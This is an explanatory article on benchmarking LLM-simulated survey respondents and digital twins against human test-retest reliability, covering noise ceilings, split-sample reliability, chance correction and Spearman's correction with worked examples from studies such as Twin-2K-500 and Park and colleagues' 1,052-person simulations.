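# Using human test-retest reliability as the benchmark for LLM-simulated human judgments

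## What a simulated respondent is, and why its human benchmark is noisy

A simulated respondent is a large language model prompted to answer questions as a described person would. Companies and social scientists use simulated respondents to fill in opinion surveys, predict choices in economic games and rate product ideas. A simulated respondent that judges texts or AI outputs is called a simulated rater. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) attribute the interest in simulated respondents to cost and scale, since their answers are cheap and arrive almost at once. The obvious way to check these answers is to compare them with real people's, but people do not always give the same answer when asked again.

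In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within a single survey. A typical respondent chose between two political candidates, compared a few similar pairs, and moments later saw the first pair again with identical wording. Across 53 such surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents picked the other option the second time. Few seem to have noticed the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

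Now suppose that a model, given a description of each respondent, matches their first answers 70% of the time. The respondents themselves matched those answers only 77% of the time when asked again, so any model, however good, would have some of this 30-point shortfall from 100%. Scoring the model fairly requires estimating how much of the shortfall is unavoidable.

### Persona, question, answer

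To simulate a respondent, a researcher gives a model a prompt that describes a person, tells the model to respond as that person, and presents the question. The description, called a persona, can be a handful of demographic facts or an archive of what one real person has said and answered before. Researchers often call a simulation based on such an archive a digital twin.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built long personas. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and one version of the persona was the interview transcript, which averaged 6,491 words. The prompt gave the model the transcript, an instruction to imitate the person, and up to four survey questions at a time, but not the person's real answers to those questions. The researchers also dropped 27 survey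 questions that were too similar to the interviewer's, because the model could have copied those answers from the transcript instead of predicting them.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used short personas that gave age, gender, income, location and ethnicity, where the company had recorded them. They then showed the model a slide describing a new personal-care product, often with a picture, and asked, "How likely are you to purchase the product?" The human participants had answered on a Likert scale, an ordered set of options, here from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). A model can reply with one of those numbers or in free text that a second step converts to a number, and the choice affects the results.

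Simulated respondents became popular after Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models given demographic prompts could reproduce group-level patterns in US political surveys. They called the simulated people "silicon samples". Researchers soon raised doubts, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts the main ones, including a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that simulated answers can misrepresent how opinion varies across a population and its subgroups. Language models write fluent, plausible survey answers whether or not anyone holds the opinions in them, so it is very important to compare those answers with people's.

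### Why people change their answers

Survey researchers have known since at least the 1940s that people may answer the same question differently when asked again. Jenke and King report that in a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, between 11% and 33% of voters reported a different vote choice when interviewers returned a month later. They give a range because some people dropped out between the interviews.

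There are two competing explanations for why people change their answers when asked the same question again. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on political issues and answer more or less at random. Others attributed the instability to badly written questions. Jenke and King tested the second explanation by comparing four questions from a national election survey with versions rewritten to follow best practice. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, but none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Asking the same lead-in question first both times, to bring the same considerations to mind, also made almost no difference.

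Their explanation is that some randomness is built into how people choose. If a person picks option A with probability p each time, independently, the chance that two answers differ is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). That is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and one half for someone who flips a coin. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked for a vote in each of four offices. Someone who wants the best result should pick A all four times, but 45% of respondents didn't. Across eight experiments of this type, an average of 50.5% didn't. The instability itself is hard to dispute, but this is weaker evidence than the 23% figure, because a person who splits four votes may be hedging on purpose or may not believe the odds.

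For scoring a simulation, the cause of the variation matters less than whether anything in the prompt could predict it. A model given only a persona cannot predict a slip of attention or a passing mood. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a survey that most respondents took again after ten days. It treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on reliability because a retest cannot by itself distinguish these temporary effects from a real change of mind.

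### The stable part and the noise

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a standard model for this, the true-score model:

answer = stable part + noise

The stable part is what the person would answer on average over many askings. The noise is whatever pushes a particular answer above or below that. If the noise is unrelated to the stable part, their variances add up (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and reliability is the stable share of the total:

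reliability = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance)

In an invented survey, half the respondents have a stable part of 2 on a five-point scale and half have a stable part of 4. The mean is 3 and everyone's stable part is 1 point away from it, so the stable variance is 1. Each time the question is asked, a respondent gives the stable answer with probability 2/3, one point less with probability 1/6 and one point more with probability 1/6. The noise variance is then 1/3, the total variance is 4/3, and the reliability is 1 ÷ (4/3) = 0.75.

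We can't observe the stable part directly, but we can estimate reliability by asking people the same questions twice and correlating their answers. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If the noise on the second occasion is independent of the noise on the first, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability, which would be 0.75 in the invented survey. Correlation doesn't measure differences in level, so a simulator that rated every product exactly one point lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

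Reliability varies widely between survey questions. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* estimates it for 293 questions from a long-running survey of Americans, using panels whose members answered three times between 2006 and 2014. Sixty-two questions scored above 0.85, another 71 scored between 0.70 and 0.85, and more than half scored at or below 0.70. Factual questions, especially about demography and religion, were generally more reliable than opinion questions. Fifteen questions scored below 0.40, most of them about discrimination or racial stereotypes. Some scores were low because of events between interviews. Employment status, for example, looked unreliable partly because a recession put people out of work. The human benchmark for a simulator tested on religious affiliation is therefore very different from the benchmark for one tested on racial stereotypes,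 and a retest figure from one set of questions is a poor guide to another.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given the noise in the answers it has to predict. The idea comes from neuroscience, where brain recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model would explain only part of them, but it applies to any noisy measurement. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* points out that without an estimate of the ceiling, one cannot tell whether a low score comes from a bad model or bad measurement.

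The ceiling can be higher than retest agreement, which is how often, or how closely, the same person gives the same answer when asked again, because a person's earlier answer contains noise and a good prediction need not. In the invented survey, people repeat their exact answer half the time: (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2. A predictor that always gave each person's stable answer would be right 2/3 of the time. Its correlation with the answers would be the square root of the reliability, about 0.87, while the correlation for a person's own earlier answer would be 0.75.

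If a model answers differently from run to run, its predictions are noisy too, which lowers the ceiling on their correlation with human judgments. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, a brain-imaging study, gives the general formula, in which the highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If reliability is 0.75 for the people and 0.9 for the simulator, the ceiling is about 0.82.

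The same reasoning gives a better target for the 70% model. If the two answers in Jenke and King's surveys are independent draws, 23% instability could arise in two extreme ways. In the first, 46% of respondents answer at random and the rest always give the same answer. The best predictor then matches all of the consistent respondents and half of the random ones, for a total of 77%. In the second, every respondent chooses their preferred option with the same probability, about 0.87, so a predictor that always names the preferred option matches 87% of answers. Any mixture of the two gives a ceiling between 77% and 87%. The model is thus 7 to 17 points below its ceiling, rather than the 30 points implied by the naive comparison.

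*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* also estimates a ceiling, based on how inconsistently different participants label the same faces. This ceiling suits a model that predicts a label from the face alone. But a simulated respondent also has a persona, which is supposed to account for some of the differences between people. Counting those differences as noise would set the standard for a simulated individual too low.

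### The average, the spread and the individual

Matching a particular person's answer, the aim so far, is only one of the things people want from a simulation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels of fidelity. At the first, the average simulated answer to each question matches the average human answer. At the second, the distribution of simulated answers also matches the distribution of human answers. At the third, each simulated person also differs from the average in the same way as the real person.

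They separate the second level from the third by shuffling, which means randomly reassigning the predictions for one question among the respondents. The average and the spread stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to an arbitrary person. The invented survey, where people's answers average 3 with a variance of 1.33, shows how this changes the scores. All four predictions below have the right average.

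| Prediction for each person | Variance of predictions | Exact matches | Correlation with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answer | 1.33 | 50% | 0.75 |
| The person's stable part | 1.00 | 67% | 0.87 |
| A randomly chosen person's answer | 1.33 | 26% | 0 |
| The number 3 for everyone | 0 | 17% | undefined |

The second row is awkward because the best possible predictions of individuals leave out the noise in real answers and so vary too little. A simulator that adds random variation to look more like a human sample will predict each person less accurately. Park and colleagues similarly warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still understate the variance of the sample.

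Which level matters depends on the use. A company choosing among ten product ideas needs the averages, or just their order. A pollster who wants to know how many people strongly oppose a policy needs the distribution of answers, and anyone who wants a stand-in for a named person needs predictions that match that person's own answers. Most published tests check only averages. This was true of 35 of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed. Another 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

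Averages are noisy too. One person's noise mostly cancels out in a large sample, but a different sample of people would still give a somewhat different average. The 57 products that Maier and colleagues studied had average ratings around 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 or 0.2 points across products. Each survey had between 150 and 400 participants. If individual ratings of a product vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 150 people has a standard error of about 0.08. Two surveys of the same product could then differ by about as much as two products do, so even a perfect simulator would rank some products differently from the survey.

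### How the retest became a benchmark

Park and colleagues introduced the retest to this field for simulations of individuals. Their participants repeated the same surveys and games about two weeks later, and the researchers compared the simulation's accuracy with each person's own consistency. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) brought the comparison to a wider audience and suggested that such simulations might one day show how people would react to a public health message or an economic shock. Maier and colleagues adapted the idea to product averages. Each of their participants answered only once. The researchers randomly split each product's participants into two halves, correlated the two halves' product averages, and used that correlation as the maximum a simulator could attain. They describe this as akin to test–retest reliability, but split-sample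 reliability is a more exact name because the method measures agreement between two groups of people rather than the consistency of each person's answers over time.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use simulated raters, for example to produce preference data, which records choices between two model outputs and is used by developers in training. Human raters are also inconsistent, so raw agreement with them understates how good a simulated rater is. But a score near the split-sample maximum would show only that the simulator orders items much as another group of people would. The simulator could reach that score without reproducing any one rater's choices.

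## Collecting the human repeat: who is asked again, and when

A benchmark for a simulator needs a second set of human answers, and there are three common ways to get one. Researchers can ask the same people again. They can ask a different group of people, or split one group in half and compare the halves. Or they can have several people judge the same item and measure how closely they agree. All three are called human reliability, but they can give very different numbers even for the same people and questions.

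### Three numbers from one survey

Suppose people rate products from 1 to 5, and ratings vary for three reasons. Some products are more appealing on average, which contributes a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2, like the upper figure for Maier and colleagues' products). People also have lasting differences in taste, which contribute 0.6. Noise contributes the remaining 0.4, for a total variance of 1.04.

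When the same person rates the same product twice, the product's appeal and the person's taste both carry over, so the correlation is (0.04 + 0.6) ÷ 1.04, or 0.62. Ratings from two different people share only the product's appeal, so they correlate at 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.04. If two separate groups of 100 people rate each product, averaging within each group reduces the combined variance of taste and noise from 1 to 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01, and the group averages correlate at 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80.

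| Human comparison | Correlation here | What a simulator that matches it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 0.62 | Predict people's answers as well as their own other answers do |
| Two groups of 100 people | 0.80 | Order the products as well as another 100 people would |
| Two individual raters | 0.04 | Agree with a rater as well as another rater does |

With 1,000 people in each group, the group correlation would rise to 0.98, even though no individual had become more consistent. A simulator that always gave a product's true average, regardless of which person it was simulating, would rank the products perfectly, but its correlation with individual ratings would be only 0.20.

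The low agreement between raters in this example comes mostly from differences in taste, so matching it would be no achievement. Inter-rater agreement is more useful when the item has a right answer, such as whether a summary contains a factual error, because disagreement then means that somebody is wrong. But if ten people each label a pair of AI outputs once, we can measure only how much they agree with each other. To measure a rater's consistency, we need the same person to label the same pair twice.

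Maier and colleagues report their main result as 90% of human test–retest reliability, but they calculated the human figure as a split-sample correlation, averaged over 2,000 random splits. The repeat survey they would have liked to run would also have used new participants. Because neither design asks the same person twice, the 90% supports only a claim about ordering products. The two halves of each sample also answered during the same survey, so a change in taste from one month to the next could not lower the human figure.

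*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses a different human comparison for each claim. It compares the simulation's error with the error between two separate human samples to judge whether simulated opinions correlate with one another as people's do. It judges the consistency of simulated people against answers from people who took the survey twice. This is better than dividing every result by a single human number.

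### How long to wait

According to Jenke and King, a retest measures noise accurately only if nothing relevant has changed since the first answer, respondents don't remember being asked, and those who drop out are neither more nor less consistent than those who stay. A longer wait gives respondents more time to forget, but it also allows more real change and usually means that more of them drop out.

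Asking people again too soon lowers the simulator's score relative to humans, while waiting too long raises it. Suppose people with no memory of their first answer would repeat it 77% of the time, and a simulator matches 70% of first answers, for a score of 91% of human agreement. If a fifth of the respondents remember their answer and repeat it, measured human agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.77, or 82%, and the simulator's score falls to 86%. If instead the wait is so long that one person in ten really changes sides, human agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23, or 72%, and the same simulator's score rises to 98%.

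That last comparison is unfair if the persona and the target answers come from the same month, because a later change of mind lowers human test-retest reliability but not the simulator's accuracy. If the task is to predict what people will say a year after the persona was built, real changes of mind limit both, and a one-year retest is the right comparison.

Jenke and King avoided most of the problem by repeating questions within a single survey, with other questions in between. Changing the number of intervening questions did not materially change their results. They report that many simpler survey questions can also be repeated this way if enough other questions come between. The 23% instability they found within a survey is close to 22%, the midpoint of the one-month range from Elmira. This is consistent with very little real change over a month, but the Elmira range, 11% to 33%, is too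 wide to establish that.

With only two interviews, it is impossible to tell a change of mind from random fluctuation, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out. Three interviews make it possible under some simplifying assumptions. Noise lowers the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor, while real change builds up over time and so lowers the correlation between the first and the third the most. If reliability is the same each time, and people's next change depends only on their current opinion, then

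reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If the correlations are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.48, reliability is 0.75. A study that stopped after two interviews would have reported 0.60 and set the benchmark for its simulator too low.

### Missing opinions or faulty questions

Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did (r₁₃ was about as high as r₂₃), so gradual change in opinion could explain very little of the switching. Converse concluded that on a given issue some people have a fixed opinion, and the rest have none and answer at random.

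Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. His model allowed for vagueness in the wording and in the answer categories. When he applied it to the main earlier study, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) supported this side. They averaged several questions about the same issue, which cancels much of the noise, and concluded that most people do hold stable policy opinions, at least on broad issues. Both camps treat most of the instability as noise but disagree about where the noise comes from. Zaller and Feldman cite panels of three and five interviews that also suggest most of the instability is noise.

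The two accounts imply different ceilings for a simulator. With 23% instability, Converse's account implies that 46% of people answer at random, and the ceiling is 77%. If everyone instead has a real preference and sometimes misreports it, the ceiling is 87%. A retest can't distinguish the two accounts, because the correlation between the two occasions is 0.54 either way if the options are equally popular overall. A third interview wouldn't distinguish them either, because under both accounts 65.5% of people would give the same answer all three times.

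The choice also affects which people the simulator should be scored on. It is safer to keep everyone and report the range of possible ceilings than to keep only people who answered the same way twice. If Converse is right, that filter would remove people who may have no opinion to predict, but half of the random answerers would repeat their answers by chance and make up 30% of the people who remained. If Achen is right, it would remove people with real opinions because they happened to misreport them once.

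Neither account fits all the evidence. If missing opinions were the main cause, people with little interest in politics should be the least consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* found that retest reliability did not fall among people with weaker party loyalties, though party loyalty is only a rough guide to political interest. Jenke and King's rewritten election questions were no more stable than the originals, which is evidence against Achen's account. If they are right that people's choices are inherently somewhat random, better wording will do little to raise the ceiling on a single question.

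Averaging several questions raises reliability, whatever causes the noise in the answers. If five questions about one issue each have a reliability of 0.54, and their noise is independent, their average has a reliability of 0.85. A simulator scored on an average of several questions therefore needs a benchmark computed from the same average, because a retest of single questions would set the standard too low.

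### The Twin-2K-500 retest

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset for testing digital twins and planned a human retest from the start. They recruited US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and sampled them by age, sex and ethnicity. Over three waves, participants answered 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on biases in judgment. The fourth wave repeated 88 of these questions, grouped into 17 tasks. Sixteen tasks were experiments, and the other was a pricing study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price.

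| Wave | Opened in 2025 | People who completed it | Tasks repeated in wave 4 | Days until wave 4 opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 January | 2,509 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 | 4 February | 2,263 | 6 | 21 |
| 3 | 11 February | 2,252 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 25 February | 2,058 | | |

In 11 of the experiments, different participants saw different versions. For example, one group read that a risky operation had succeeded, another read that it had failed, and both rated the surgeon's decision. Each participant saw the same version in wave 4 as before. Otherwise, a changed rating might have been a reasonable response to a different story.

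For questions with two options, the score was 1 if the two answers matched and 0 if they didn't. For other questions, it was 1 minus the distance between the answers as a share of the scale's range, so answers one point apart on a five-point scale scored 0.75. Two questions had no upper limit, so the researchers first converted those answers to deciles. They averaged the scores within each task and then across the 17 tasks. People's average agreement with their own earlier answers was 81.72%.

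This scale gives a lot of credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.17%, so human consistency was only about 23 points better than chance. The researchers' main simulation scored 71.72%. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested other models on the same tasks and reported scores between 67.8% and 72.0%. Every task also has equal weight, so the pricing study, with its 40 decisions, counts only as much as a single choice between lotteries.

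Ahn and colleagues analyzed 49 of the repeated questions more strictly. They subtracted each question's average from the answers on each occasion, so that differences between the questions' average ratings couldn't inflate the result, and then correlated people's two sets of answers. The correlation was 0.61, so about 39% of the variation between people was noise, even though 82% agreement sounds fairly consistent. People answering higher or lower across all questions on the second occasion accounted for only 1.3 percentage points of the noise, and changes on particular questions accounted for the other 37.5. A mood that made people more positive about everything therefore can't have been the main cause.

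The averages hardly changed between waves. In one task, participants decided whether to accept a vaccine that carried a risk of death but prevented a more dangerous disease, and 45.1% refused it in wave 2 and 44.8% in wave 4. The average demand curves from the pricing study were nearly identical in waves 3 and 4. In this dataset, the human benchmark is therefore much harder to match for a simulator that aims only to reproduce averages than for one that aims to reproduce individuals.

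### Comparing the gaps

Toubia and colleagues waited two to four weeks, depending on the task, before asking participants again, and Park and colleagues waited about two weeks. Other studies have used gaps from a few minutes to two years.

| Gap | Questions | Change or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Choices between two options, mostly political candidates (Jenke and King) | 23.0% changed |
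| Ten days | Political opinions on a seven-point scale (*Latent-Predisposition Personas*) | 8.1% crossed the midpoint |
| Two to four weeks | Judgment tasks and purchases (Toubia and colleagues) | 81.72% agreement |
| One month | Vote choice in 1948 | 11–33% changed |
| Two years | Policy issues, 1956–60 | About 35% not on the same side |

People changed their answers nearly three times as often within minutes as they did over ten days, probably because the questions differed. Someone who strongly supports a policy can move two points on a seven-point scale without crossing the midpoint, while a choice between two invented candidates may be close to a toss-up. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of the time gap. Measuring it would require repeating the same questions after several different gaps, and Twin-2K-500 repeated each task only once.

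These results don't show that two or four weeks is better than ten days, but two years is clearly too long when the simulated people are retested immediately. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* could not avoid this mismatch for one of its three surveys, the General Social Survey, because the human retest came from interviews in 2006 and 2008. In that comparison, real opinion change over the two years lowers the measured reliability of the people but not of the model.

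### Planning the second wave

The repeated questions should be the ones on which the simulator will be scored, as they were in Twin-2K-500. Repeating more of them gives a better estimate of overall consistency, but the precision of the estimate for any single question depends on how many people answer it twice. If 77% of respondents repeat their answer, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 people and 2 points with 400. A long list also takes more of participants' time. The fourth wave of Twin-2K-500 took them an average of 24 minutes.

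Dropout can bias the result if careless respondents are the first to leave. Toubia and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for finishing all four waves, and only 96 of the 2,154 people invited to the last wave failed to complete it. If all 96 had scored 0%, average agreement would have been 78%, and if all had scored 100%, it would have been 83%. But another 355 people had left after wave 1 and before the last wave, and including them widens the range to 67% to 85%. These bounds are extreme, but they show that counting only final-wave dropout can understate the possible bias. The simulator's accuracy should at least be measured on the same people as the human figure.

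Respondents shouldn't see their earlier answers when they answer again, and the model shouldn't see any answers to the repeated questions. Toubia and colleagues kept each person's persona, original answers to the test questions and repeated answers in three separate files. They suggest that other researchers could combine all four waves to build richer twins. Anyone who does so needs new test questions, because a model could copy a person's wave 4 answers and score 81.72% without predicting anything.

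Studies should report the human figure for each question or task, along with the average, because an average can hide where a simulator fails. In the General Social Survey, reliability ranged from below 0.40 to above 0.85, and in Converse's panel, party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy. If people's retest agreement is 95% on one question and 65% on another, a simulator that scores 75% and 65% reaches 88% of the human average, even though it matches human consistency on the second question and is 20 points short on the first.

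Researchers who haven't retested their own participants sometimes use a reliability estimate from other studies. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared models' consistency across 68 questions with a single value of 0.78, pooled from published human studies. Ahn and colleagues needed a ceiling for 18 studies whose participants had answered only once, so they assumed the same 61% stable share as in Twin-2K-500. That is easier to defend because the participants came from the same pool and the researchers checked how other values would change their estimates. But the questions were different, and asking even a few hundred of the participants again would have tested the assumption directly.

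## Computing the ceiling and the score

Once researchers have two sets of human answers, they can usually compute the score with a single division. For predictions of individuals, they divide the simulator's accuracy by people's retest agreement to get normalized accuracy. For averages, such as the mean rating of each product, they divide the correlation between simulated and human averages by the correlation between the averages of two groups of people to get correlation attainment. A perfect simulator would usually score more than 100% on both measures, so neither should be read as a percentage of the best possible score.

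### Normalized accuracy

Park and colleagues used the first score. Each participant gave an interview, answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The retest covered everything except the interview. The researchers simulated each person with five different personas. When a persona included survey answers, they removed the one the model had to predict.

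The score covers the 150 survey questions that did not overlap with the interview. A prediction was correct only if it exactly matched the person's first answer.

normalized accuracy = simulator's accuracy ÷ retest agreement

The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below, which is not in the study, corrects for lucky guesses.

| Persona or comparison | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Corrected for chance |
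|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The study's headline score has changed from version to version. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, gave the best-known figure, 85%, for simulations built from interviews. A revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both, compared with 74% for demographic facts alone. The first three figures match the latest version's results for an older model, GPT-4o. The human answers are the same ones collected in 2024,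 so the later rise to 0.88 and 0.92 seems to come from a better model.

Dividing accuracy by retest agreement helps when some questions get more repeatable answers than others. Park and colleagues sorted 121 questions into thirds by how stable people's underlying opinions are over two years. The simulation given both interview and survey answers was 68.8% accurate on the least stable third, 67.5% on the middle third and 74.7% on the most stable. Retest agreement was 74.6%, 77.4% and 81.7%, so the ratios were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.91. Most of the simulator's apparent advantage on stable topics came from people being easier to predict there.

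The researchers preregistered normalized accuracy, but the latest version of the study leads with raw accuracy and reports retest agreement beside it. This is better because readers can compute whichever ratio they need.

### Allowing for chance

Random guessing gets a normalized accuracy of 0.44, because many survey questions have only two or three options. A score of 0.88 is therefore much less than twice as good as 0.44 in any useful sense. One remedy is to subtract the accuracy of guessing from both parts of the ratio:

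chance-corrected score = (accuracy − guessing) ÷ (retest agreement − guessing)

For the interview simulation this is (69.4 − 35.2) ÷ (79.5 − 35.2), or 0.77. The correction lowers weak simulators' scores more. The demographic simulation falls from 0.77 to 0.57, while the best one falls from 0.92 to 0.85.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some answers are far more popular than others. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, accounts for this. It estimates how often two sets of answers would match by chance, given how often each answer occurs, then rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. On 67 questions about politics, simulations built from short self-descriptions matched people's answers 59% of the time, and people matched their own answers 78% of the time, which gives a normalized accuracy of 0.76. But kappa was 0.07 for the simulations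 and 0.56 for people, so the simulations' ratio to the human benchmark was only one eighth after correcting for chance. For simulations built from interviews and survey answers, the ratio of accuracies was 0.91 and the ratio of kappas was 0.73.

### Averaging the ratios

Researchers can divide the average accuracy by the average retest agreement, or compute a ratio for each person and average the ratios. The two methods give nearly the same result on the survey questions. Dividing the interview simulation's average accuracy of 69.4% by the average retest agreement of 79.5% gives 0.87, and averaging each person's ratio gives the reported figure of 0.88.

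For personality, Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five trait scores from the questionnaire (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with the five simulated scores. The correlation averaged 0.86 for the best simulation and 0.95 for participants' own retest. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the reported normalized score is 1.00. That score implies that the simulation fully matched people's consistency, even though its average error on the five-point scale was larger, at 0.47 points against 0.30 for the retest.

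Two invented people show how this can happen. The first has a retest correlation of 0.90 and a simulator correlation of 0.72, for a ratio of 0.80. The second has 0.50 and 0.60, for a ratio of 1.20. The ratios average 1.00, even though the simulator's mean correlation (0.66) is lower than the retest mean (0.70). People with low retest correlations get large ratios, and a correlation based on five numbers can easily be low by chance. The 150 survey questions give a much steadier denominator. It is safer to average each correlation across people before dividing.

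Averaging correlations with Fisher's z-transformation can be misleading when some of them are at or near 1. The study converts each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which stretches the scale near 1, then averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. A correlation of exactly 1 would become infinite, so the researchers replaced it with 0.999999, which becomes 7.25. A correlation of 0.50 becomes only 0.55. If 12% of people repeated all their choices exactly and everyone else had a correlation of 0.50, the plain average would be 0.56 and the Fisher average 0.87.

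This may partly explain why people look so consistent in the economic games, where they made choices such as how to divide money with a stranger or whether to cooperate. Their average retest correlation was 0.90 when the researchers correlated each person's five choices across the two occasions, but only 0.44 when they took one game at a time and correlated across people. A predictor can raise its score on the first measure by predicting which games most people give more money in, whereas the second depends on predicting which people give more. The best survey simulation scored 0.45 on the first measure, half the human figure, and 0.11 on the second, a quarter of it. Anyone quoting a normalized correlation therefore needs to say whether it was calculated across questions or across people.

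The experiments require a different measure because their result is the difference between two groups. Effect sizes simulated with the same personas correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, but there were only five experiments, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The simulated effects were also too large, by a median factor of 4.9. A correlation doesn't reflect that error, but a researcher who used the simulated effects to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

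### Why retest agreement is not the maximum

If a person answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

For two-option questions, retest agreement limits how high the ceiling can be. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p, and let m be the distance between 2p and 1, so that m is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who always gives the same answer. Then

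retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²) ÷ 2

best possible accuracy = the larger of p and 1 − p = (1 + m) ÷ 2

Now average over people and questions, and call the average retest agreement a. Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the ceiling is at least a. The average of m also can't exceed the square root of the average of m², because a variance can't be negative. The first equation makes the average of m² equal to 2a − 1, so

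a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

These limits are the same two extremes that gave 77% and 87% for Jenke and King's surveys.

On the 52 two-option questions in Park and colleagues' study, people repeated 88.4% of their answers, which puts the ceiling between 88.4% and 93.8%. The best simulation without special training was right 83.8% of the time. That is 95% of retest agreement but could be as little as 89% of the ceiling.

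A similar argument works for any number of options. If a person's most likely answer has probability q, the best predictor is right with probability q. Retest agreement, a, is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options, which is at least q² and at most q. The ceiling q therefore lies between a and √a, and the same bounds hold for averages. Averaged over all 150 questions, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89.2%, so the best simulation's 72.8% is between 82% and 92% of what was possible, and the reported 0.92 is the top of that range.

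The same applies to errors measured as distances. If the noise on the two occasions is independent and has the same normal distribution, the difference between a person's two answers has twice the variance of the noise in one answer. A perfect predictor's average error would then be 1 ÷ √2, or 71%, of the retest error. In the economic games, the retest error was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests a minimum of around 0.15, although real choices in these games cluster at certain values and only roughly fit a normal distribution. The simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29.

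All these limits are too high if people remembered their first answers at the retest. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's panels for 131 questions. The retest correlation averaged 0.81 and the panel reliability averaged 0.73, and the retest figure was higher for 108 of the questions. The researchers conclude that opinions changed little over two weeks, and that memory or the online format may have made people look more consistent.

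The timing favors the simulator, because the personas came from the same session as the answers the model had to predict. When the researchers scored the simulations against the second session, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for personas based on interviews and survey answers, from 69.4% to 68.5% for those based on interviews alone, and hardly at all for those based on demographic facts. One likely explanation is that survey answers partly reflect a person's mood that day, which helps predict their other answers from the same day. Against the second session, the best simulation's normalized accuracy is 0.89.

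### Spearman's correction

For correlations there is an older and better method than dividing by the retest figure. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that noise shrinks the correlation between two measurements by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = noise-free correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root, which is the noise ceiling described earlier, estimates the noise-free correlation. Correcting a correlation for noise is therefore the same calculation as expressing it as a share of the ceiling.

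Exact-match accuracy has no equivalent correction, so Park and colleagues also computed latent correlations, which estimate how strongly two sets of answers would correlate if people answered on a continuous scale instead of picking from a few options. They estimated human reliability from the retest and the simulator's reliability by running it twice. The simulator's two runs correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so nearly all the correction was for inconsistency in the human answers.

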